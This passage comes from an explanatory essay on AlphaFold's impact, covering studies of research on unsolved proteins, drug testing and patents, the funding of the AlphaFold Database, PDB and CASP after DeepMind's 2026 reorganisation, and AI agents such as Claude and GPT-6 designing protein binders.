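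SwissProt's curators also attach papers to each protein, choosing those with strong evidence about it and skipping reviews and papers that repeat earlier findings. Hill and Stein excluded papers about structures themselves and counted the remaining papers from 2017 to 2024. A paper can concern several proteins (the curators linked the Vienna group's fertilisation study to eight), so Hill and Stein counted in three ways: giving each protein full credit for a paper, splitting the credit equally among its proteins, and counting only papers about a single protein.

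The two groups started from very different levels. From 2017 to 2020, the average solved protein had 2.5 papers by the fractional count and the average unsolved protein had 0.17. One extra paper would be a modest change for the first and an enormous one for the second, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth:

E[Yᵢₜ] = exp( α + γ · Postₜ + λ · Unsolvedᵢ + β · Postₜ · Unsolvedᵢ )

Y is the number of papers on protein i in year t. Postₜ is 1 from 2022, and Unsolvedᵢ is 1 for a protein with no experimental structure before the release. λ accounts for the lower starting level of unsolved proteins, γ for the change in the solved group, and β for any additional change in the unsolved group.

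With fractional paper counts, β was 0.201. Since exp(0.201) ≈ 1.22, research on unsolved proteins rose by 22% relative to research on solved ones. The other two counts gave increases of 16% and 25%. The gap widened over time and reached 35% to 40% by 2024.

These rises are relative, because the number of curated papers fell in both groups. γ was −0.497, so solved proteins received papers at 61% of their earlier rate (exp(−0.497) ≈ 0.61). Unsolved proteins received them at 74% of theirs (exp(−0.497 + 0.201) ≈ 0.74), and the ratio of the two gives the 22% relative rise. Given the sizes of the two groups, these rates imply that unsolved proteins' share of the curated papers rose from about 44% to about 49%.

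Much of the fall is probably due to the time curators need to work through new papers. If curators with a backlog prioritized poorly understood proteins, the same gap would appear even if biologists hadn't changed what they studied.

The rise covered several kinds of research. Papers on what proteins do, about half of the total, increased first, but by only 16%. Papers on disease, on how proteins interact, on their sequences and on where and when cells make them began to increase around 2023, with relative rises of between 60% and 100% by 2024. The number of papers on phenotypes, the visible effects of changing a gene, did not change. This may be because biologists can disable a gene and observe the effects in a mouse without knowing the protein's shape.

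### Evidence that AlphaFold was the cause

Before 2021, papers on the two groups followed similar trends, so the gap does not continue an earlier shift towards unsolved proteins. AlphaFold's average confidence was almost the same for both groups, at about 88 out of 100.

The result depends somewhat on which proteins count as solved. About 40% of the proteins had a fairly close relative with an experimental structure, which might already have given biologists a usable model. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if another with a 30% similar sequence had been solved, the relative rise shrank to between 7% and 17%. Some shrinkage makes sense, because the solved group then included many proteins for which the prediction was still an improvement.

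Another check used a gap in the AlphaFold Database, which leaves out chains of about 15 amino acids or fewer. Hill and Stein took 10,280 unsolved proteins with 10 to 50 amino acids and compared those just too short for a prediction with those that received one. Research on the predicted proteins rose about fourteenfold relative to the others. The estimate for 2024 alone ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold rise, so this check supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size. The comparison is also limited because a chain of 12 amino acids is a poor substitute for one of 45.

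Citations are more direct evidence. By 2024, about 2% of the protein papers in the sample cited AlphaFold's method paper or one of the two main papers on its database, a large share for so broad a field. Papers about unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, as one would expect if the predictions were drawing biologists to unsolved proteins.

But 2% is too little to explain the whole rise. Even if none of the papers citing AlphaFold in 2024 would have existed without it, removing them would cut the count for unsolved proteins by only 2% or 3%. Cancelling a 35% rise would take a 26% cut (1 − 1/1.35). So if AlphaFold caused the full rise, most of the papers it led to do not cite it.

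AlphaFold may have influenced research that doesn't cite it. Hill and Stein suspect that many users neglect to cite it, and a biologist who glances at a predicted structure before choosing a protein has little reason to. Other researchers may follow up a discovery that someone else made with AlphaFold. Other causes, such as new money for neglected proteins, could also explain the numbers, but the trend was flat before 2021, so any such cause would have had to start around then.

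### Papers that use structures

Without relying on SwissProt's curators, Sun and colleagues analyzed 2.89 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 in which a text-mining program had identified genes in the title or abstract. They used a language model to identify papers that used structural information, for instance to design a drug or work out a mechanism, and found 248,191. The share of papers using structural information had been growing by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2's release, and grew by 0.46 percentage points a year afterward.

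Within this group, the share of papers on genes with no experimental structure had been falling as laboratories solved more structures. After 2021 it began to rise. By 2025 it was 5.58 percentage points above the earlier trend, a rise of 21.7% on the level before AlphaFold 2. In a comparison group of papers that mentioned genes but did not use structures, the share continued to fall. The difference between the groups was 5.22 points.

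Sun and colleagues also looked at human genes that biologists have neglected. Earlier research had used each gene's chemical, physical and biological properties to predict how much attention it would attract, and had flagged 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as possibly understudied in the early 2010s. The share of structure-using papers on these genes fell until 2021 and then levelled off. The estimated gain is 3.24 percentage points, or 29% of the 2020 level. Most of this gain is avoided decline, so the estimate again depends on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line.

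A less flattering explanation for both results is that AlphaFold changed which papers counted as using structures. Before 2021, a paper on a protein with no solved structure could rarely use one, so the language model would have put it in the comparison group. After 2021, the same paper could include a picture of an AlphaFold model and count as a structure-using paper. The share of unsolved genes among structure-using papers would then rise even if no biologist switched genes.

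This objection does not apply to Hill and Stein's study, because it counts papers whether or not they use a structure. Sun and colleagues' study avoids the possible bias from curators. Since the two studies have different weaknesses but agree on the direction of the effect, AlphaFold probably did draw some attention to unfamiliar proteins. The size of the shift is much less certain.

### Early drug testing

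Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Once researchers have reason to think a protein matters in a disease, chemists mix it with candidate molecules and measure which ones bind to or block it.

Hill and Stein counted these measurements in ChEMBL, a public database that collects them mainly from scientific papers. Each record, called an activity, describes one compound tested against one target. Chemists concentrate on very few proteins. The serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants block, has 16,113 activities from 963 experiments, while only about 1% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had any recorded activity between 2017 and 2024.

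They repeated their comparison with activities in place of papers and found no measurable rise for unsolved proteins. β was 0.021, equivalent to 2%, with a standard error of 0.137. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.137 = −0.25 to 0.29

This interval corresponds to anything from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. It includes the 22% rise that Hill and Stein found for papers, so it does not establish that drug testing responded less than basic research did. The data rule out only a very large response in published work.

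Unpublished work could look different. Drug companies do much of this testing and often don't publish the results. They also have the strongest motive to act quickly and secretly when a target's structure becomes available. Individual projects have started from predictions, including the one Zakharova cites.

Approved drugs would take longer still. Hill and Stein put the usual development time at 10 to 15 years, and considered it too early to expect even clinical trials of drugs developed from these predictions. The HIV drug saquinavir went from the first structures of its target to approval in six years because regulators hurried during the AIDS epidemic. A project that began with a prediction in July 2021 would produce an approved drug in 2027 at that pace, or between 2031 and 2036 at the usual pace.

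### Patents and clinical articles

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson looked for earlier signs of practical use. They checked whether patents and clinical articles cited research that built on AlphaFold 2 more often than they cited ordinary structural biology. They did this separately for papers, laboratories and individual researchers, with mixed results:

| Outcome | Papers | Laboratories | Researchers |
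|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +34.2% | +22.6% |
| Chance of a citation in a clinical article | About double | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Work on disease | No clear difference | +5.0% | +9.3% |

The patent figures are less impressive when compared with those for other new methods. Among papers and individual researchers, work that built on other recent advances in protein structure prediction had a similar advantage. AlphaFold 2 stood out from other AI methods only among laboratories. Much of the advantage may come from working with any influential new method, as with citations in other papers.

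Patents that cite papers building directly on AlphaFold 2 are mostly in areas such as machine learning and genetic engineering. Drugs dominate only among patents that cite research further removed from AlphaFold 2.

The clinical result has a related weakness, because it comes entirely from papers that cite AlphaFold 2 indirectly, through one or more other papers. The research in such a paper may not have used AlphaFold 2 at all. About 681,000 papers are linked to AlphaFold 2 through these citation chains, but each of the comparison methods has between 525,000 and 612,000, so an indirect link is weak evidence of actual use. Only four clinical articles cited any of the three core AlphaFold papers directly.

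The study also reports some results inconsistently, so they need to be read with some care. The number of patents that cite papers building directly on AlphaFold 2 is 100 in the summary but 607 in the main text. One statement in the discussion, that laboratories and researchers showed no increase in disease research, contradicts the results in the table.

Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, calls the effect on applied work "moderate and mixed" and offers two reasons: five years may be too short to see applications, and AlphaFold 2 helps with only a small part of the work between a discovery and a product.

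### Whether other steps limit progress

Hill and Stein favour an explanation like Richardson's second one. Before a company pays for drug testing, it needs evidence that blocking the protein would help patients. Biologists get that evidence by disabling genes in cells and animals, and a predicted structure does not replace those experiments. Biologists had yet to do most of this work on the unsolved proteins, which had attracted few papers before 2021.

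The other steps in drug development can limit how much time structure prediction saves. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, and one of those years is spent determining its target's structure. An instant, perfect prediction would shorten the project by about 8%, to eleven years. The real saving could be smaller, because laboratories often study a protein's structure and function at the same time. But this calculation leaves out projects that nobody would have started without a prediction, which may be where AlphaFold matters most.

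Another possibility is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that make good drug targets. Hill and Stein doubt this. They cite a US government programme on neglected targets, which estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. This estimate does not settle the matter, because a protein that has no drug may still have had an experimental structure for decades.

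The limits of the predictions may also be part of the problem. AlphaFold 2 does not predict where a drug binds, and some details it predicts with high confidence are wrong, so chemists might reasonably wait for an experimental structure before designing molecules to fit a binding site.

Evidence from other fields fits the idea that experiments have become the limiting step. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they wanted more help checking its output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the respondents had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI does less well still constrain discovery.

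The fertilisation study shows how such a backlog can arise in protein research, since AlphaFold-Multimer scored thousands of protein pairs and the Vienna group could follow up only a few.

The survey is weaker evidence about AlphaFold itself because it covers many fields and all kinds of AI, including chatbots, and relies on scientists' own estimates. Most of its authors work for Google, although a growing backlog of untested ideas does not make the company look good. The backlog could also mean only that ideas have become easier to produce and that many are not worth testing.

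Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, give another reason to consider chatbots separately from AlphaFold. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Saving time on a manuscript does little to relieve a shortage of experiments, whereas AlphaFold does make some experiments easier, such as those that use molecular replacement.

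Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If a lack of biological knowledge is holding drug research back, testing should rise first for the unsolved proteins that biologists had already linked to a disease before 2021, and later for those that have appeared in disease papers since 2023. If the obstacle is the quality of the predicted binding sites, AlphaFold 3 and its independent copies should help more, because they can place a drug in the protein. If laboratories had already solved most of the good targets, drug testing on the rest should stay low however much biologists learn about them.

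## 2026: who maintains the tools, and AI systems that use them

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to other work. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that some now work on projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Some went to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors have left the company.

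John Jumper had already moved to a Google group working to improve the company's coding models when he announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are following him. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes his move as part of a week of departures across the large AI companies. On 5 August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

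Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science group, told the Financial Times that the strategy for nine years had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, but that it "has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems that help with scientific research in general and may eventually automate parts of it. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* considers a less flattering interpretation, that the lab best known for deep science has joined the language-model race like everyone else. It also calls an "AI scientist" a vaguer goal than predicting a protein's structure. That seems right, because DeepMind could find out in one season of CASP whether AlphaFold had succeeded, and no comparable test exists for a system meant to help with any kind of science.

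CASP's founder John Moult told Scientific American that the breakup was "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem where success or failure would be clear, and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group's earlier work on prediction helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. But Moult added that nobody has fully solved how proteins switch between shapes or how other molecules bind to them.

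A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The public database and the prediction server stayed online throughout, so running them evidently does not require the whole original team, though someone still has to pay for the computers, add new proteins and fix mistakes.

### The AlphaFold Database

Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI run the AlphaFold Database together. Its home page gives no budget, so it is unclear what each pays. Outside groups now do part of the work. For the September 2026 update, EMBL-EBI credits Google DeepMind, several academic laboratories, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics. Besides the pairs of different viral proteins, the collaboration supplied 2,749 confident models of a viral protein bound to a copy of itself. Another laboratory contributed 4,681 more from its own collection.

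If the database closed, its existing predictions could survive because the licence lets anyone copy and republish them, but somebody would have to host more than 260 million files. Biologists would lose the site where they look proteins up, and newly discovered sequences would no longer get a prediction automatically. Laboratories could still run ColabFold for single proteins or use another collection. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2, a successor to ESMFold.

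The AlphaFold Server is more vulnerable than the database, because academics are not allowed to republish AlphaFold 3's weights. If the server closed, a cell biologist who cannot install software would need someone to host one of the independent reproductions of the model on a website.

### The Protein Data Bank

Governments pay for most of the PDB. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts federal funding for the American centre at $49.4 million through 2028, compared with $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. The money comes from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and three institutes of the NIH. If the new grants also cover five years, that is about $9.9 million a year, a rise of 44% before inflation. Users download about 10 million files from the archive a day, so even if the American centre spent all its money on serving them, each download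 would cost less than a third of a cent.

The centre's outside advisory committee met in April 2026 under Paul Adams, the Berkeley Lab scientist who had warned against relying on predictions to fit drugs into binding sites. Seven of the 17 members attended. According to RCSB PDB's *Report of April 22nd Annual Meeting*, the committee had high confidence in the centre's direction but considered AI strategy and leadership the most urgent problems. The centre is looking for a successor to its director, Stephen Burley, and the committee urged Rutgers to stop delaying a purchase order needed for the recruitment.

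The committee also wanted the centre to plan more directly for AI in its 2028 funding proposal and to recruit advisers who know the subject. It asked for a policy on access by AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves and may fetch data without a person requesting each file. It recommended OpenFold or similarly open tools for predicted structures. It did not explain this choice in its summary, but Google's control over AlphaFold 3's terms is a likely reason.

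If American funding stopped, the existing structures would survive, because the European and Japanese centres share the archive. Those centres would have to take over depositions from the Americas, probably without extra money, and the queue for curation would grow. If the whole archive stopped accepting structures, laboratories could not meet the journals' deposition rules, and nobody would routinely check new structures against their data in a common format. The damage could take years to become obvious, because AlphaFold 2 is already trained and would keep working without the PDB. The developers of later systems would suffer most, because they need new experimental examples of proteins changing shape and binding drugs.

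### CASP

NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a grant of $638,990 for fiscal 2024, roughly a fifteenth of the American PDB centre's yearly funding. The project period ended on 31 May 2025. That October, the structural bioinformatician Joe Greener (2025) wrote that CASP had "struggled for funding" and had "been given a reprieve by Google", but he gave no amount or conditions. CASP's website still names the NIH's general medical sciences institute as a sponsor, so Google's share of the current budget is unclear.

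A company whose program won the contest is therefore helping to pay for it. CASP has some protection against favouritism, since its assessors are not allowed to compete in the part they assess, and there is no sign that Google's money has influenced the results. A more likely problem is that Google will stop paying, now that DeepMind has moved on from the problem CASP tests.

The 2026 round of CASP went ahead, with its results conference in Rome at the end of November. In the previous round, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models, and CASP (2026) noted signs of a plateau. The 2026 round therefore concentrated on problems where deep learning still does badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and proteins that take several shapes.

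*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein-structure prediction competition, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their candidate structures. The report comes from the Tianjin centre itself and gives rankings, which do not show whether predictions of immune complexes are now accurate enough to rely on.

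Prediction programs would still work without CASP, but developers would again have to test them mainly on proteins with public structures, which was the problem Moult set out to solve in 1994. The problem has become more serious with general AI models, because a model trained on much of the internet may have had the answers in its training data. CASP would end if laboratories stopped solving new structures.

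### An AI agent that runs structure predictors

General AI models can now install and run structure predictors themselves, as one step in a longer task. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) documents an unusually complete example from Anthropic, in which the task was to design binders, small new proteins that attach to a chosen target. A binder can be a starting point for a drug, for instance if it blocks the place where a virus attaches to a cell.

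People at Anthropic chose 16 targets, supplied a computing budget and wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of it was scientific guidance, and the rest explained how to manage time, money and a team of subordinate agents. The protocol did not specify where on a target to bind. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, then worked for 24 hours on a single target or 48 hours on 14 at once. In each campaign, Claude:

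1. read about the target and chose which part of its surface to aim at;
2. installed public design programs, generated backbones with them, and used other programs to find a sequence for each backbone;
3. ran structure predictors on each candidate together with the target, to see whether they were predicted to bind as intended;
4. revised the most promising candidates and ran the predictors again;
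5. ranked the best 30 designs for each target.

The protocol told Claude how to score the candidates in the third step. Apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, the score is:

S = Σₘ [ z(cₘ) + ¼ z(aₘ) ]

The sum runs over three predictors: ESMFold2, a faster version of it, and Protenix v2, from ByteDance's series of AlphaFold 3 copies. cₘ is predictor m's confidence that the two proteins bind as it predicts, and aₘ is how closely its prediction agrees with the intended design. z converts each number into standard deviations above the average for that target. If a candidate is 2 standard deviations above average for confidence and average for agreement on all three predictors, it scores 3 × 2 = 6. With the two values reversed, it scores 3 × ½ = 1.5.

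Anthropic had first tried the predictors on 3,532 designs that other researchers had tested. The combined confidence scores of the three reached 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3, on a scale where 1 means ranking every true binder ahead of every failure. AlphaFold 3's licence would have ruled out using its weights even if the model had scored higher.

Two outside laboratories made the designs exactly as Claude delivered them. One target clumped together and gave no usable result. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one design that bound. Of the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound.

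The failures show how much the agent depended on its predictors. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, from the bacterium *E. coli*, bound to it. Their confidence scores from the predictors were nearly the same as those of the 90 designs for VEGF-A, a protein that stimulates blood-vessel growth, yet 54 of the VEGF-A designs bound. Claude's own ranking separated binders from failures about as well as the predictors' scores did. Claude took over much of the planning and computer work but added little to the prediction of which designs would bind.

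For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an open competition. That comparison favours Claude somewhat, because its reading list included the competition's results. Anthropic did not have human experts run the same campaigns with the same budget, and nobody has determined the structure of any design or tested whether it does anything useful once bound. Anthropic sells Claude, but the outside measurements and published data make the main result fairly easy to check. The paper lists Claude Science, the company's software for researchers, as an author ahead of its one human author, which journals that follow the ICMJE's rules would not allow.

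### Models that try to do without them

OpenAI tested how much of this work a general model can do with its own reasoning and ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports evidence of binding to five targets. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 small proteins, and 35 of them bound (10.9%), according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The successes were uneven:

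| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

The models worked out both the shapes and the sequences without calling specialised biology models, but specialised structure predictors helped narrow down the candidates, so the experiment did not show that a general model could do the whole job alone. In a separate test, the models redesigned the loops that antibodies use to grip their targets, and 70% of 182 designs bound. OpenAI acknowledges that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and that memory may have helped them on some computer benchmarks.

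Four of the five targets also appear in Anthropic's study, but the overall rates of 11% and 27% are not a fair comparison of the two companies' models. The laboratories and the mix of targets differed, and Claude could use specialised programs at every stage.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng 2026) tested how well twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could predict structures from the 2024 CASP round without using any other neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. By Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, 56.9 means the overall fold is roughly right, and 24.1 is close to random.

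The agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when the database contained a close relative of the protein, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found none. Although the agents can write their own software, their approach looks a lot like the old method of modelling a protein on a homolog.

The agents also could not reliably judge whether a predicted structure was good. When they used physical energy calculations or the Rosetta program to choose the better of two attempts, they did barely better than chance. So a biologist would get a structure without a trustworthy equivalent of pLDDT, a serious drawback even when the structure is good.

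In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues against recent claims that general models will soon make specialised ones obsolete. Zheng's results support part of this argument, since the agents did much worse without databases. The results also suggest that the agents had not simply memorised the CASP structures, which were public by then, because if they had, they should have done better without databases. At present, a general model can replace a structure predictor mainly for proteins that were already the easiest to predict.

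### Whether an agent is still a tool

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of whatever sequence a biologist gives it. Claude decided which part of a protein to target and which programs to run, and a future agent might choose the protein too. "Tool" is less obviously the right word for such a system.

One can argue that it is. People at Anthropic set the goal, wrote the scoring rule and required Claude to use at least seven design programs. They also answer for the results. A laboratory that orders an analysis from an outside company often lets that company choose the equipment, and still treats the analysis as a service. Claude's campaigns also fall short of the standard met by King's robot Adam, which revised its hypotheses after each experiment. Claude's work ended before any laboratory results came back, including those showing that its designs for maltose-binding protein had failed.

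The opposing argument is that choosing the method is part of doing research. A crystallographer decides whether AlphaFold 2 suits a problem and how far to trust its answer. Claude made many such decisions, including when a design needed more work, and a laboratory would normally hire an expert to make them. Colleagues would probably call a person who made the same decisions a researcher. Scientists could also hand over more of the question without a new kind of system. They could ask an agent to find a protein worth blocking in a particular disease, instead of naming the target, and give it the laboratory's measurements before it designs a second round.

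The first argument is stronger when applied to the agent's role at the beginning and end of the project, and the second when applied to its role in the middle. In Anthropic's study, Claude worked much like a skilled assistant following a detailed protocol. It did more than a tool does, but it didn't run a research programme. An agent that chose its own targets and learned from the experiments would be hard to call a tool in any ordinary sense, even if a person remained legally responsible for it.

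Structure predictors are still tools when AI agents use them, and agents may use them far more than people do. Agents also make open licences more important, because an agent-run campaign that has to install its software within the first hour has no time for Google to approve a request for AlphaFold 3's weights.
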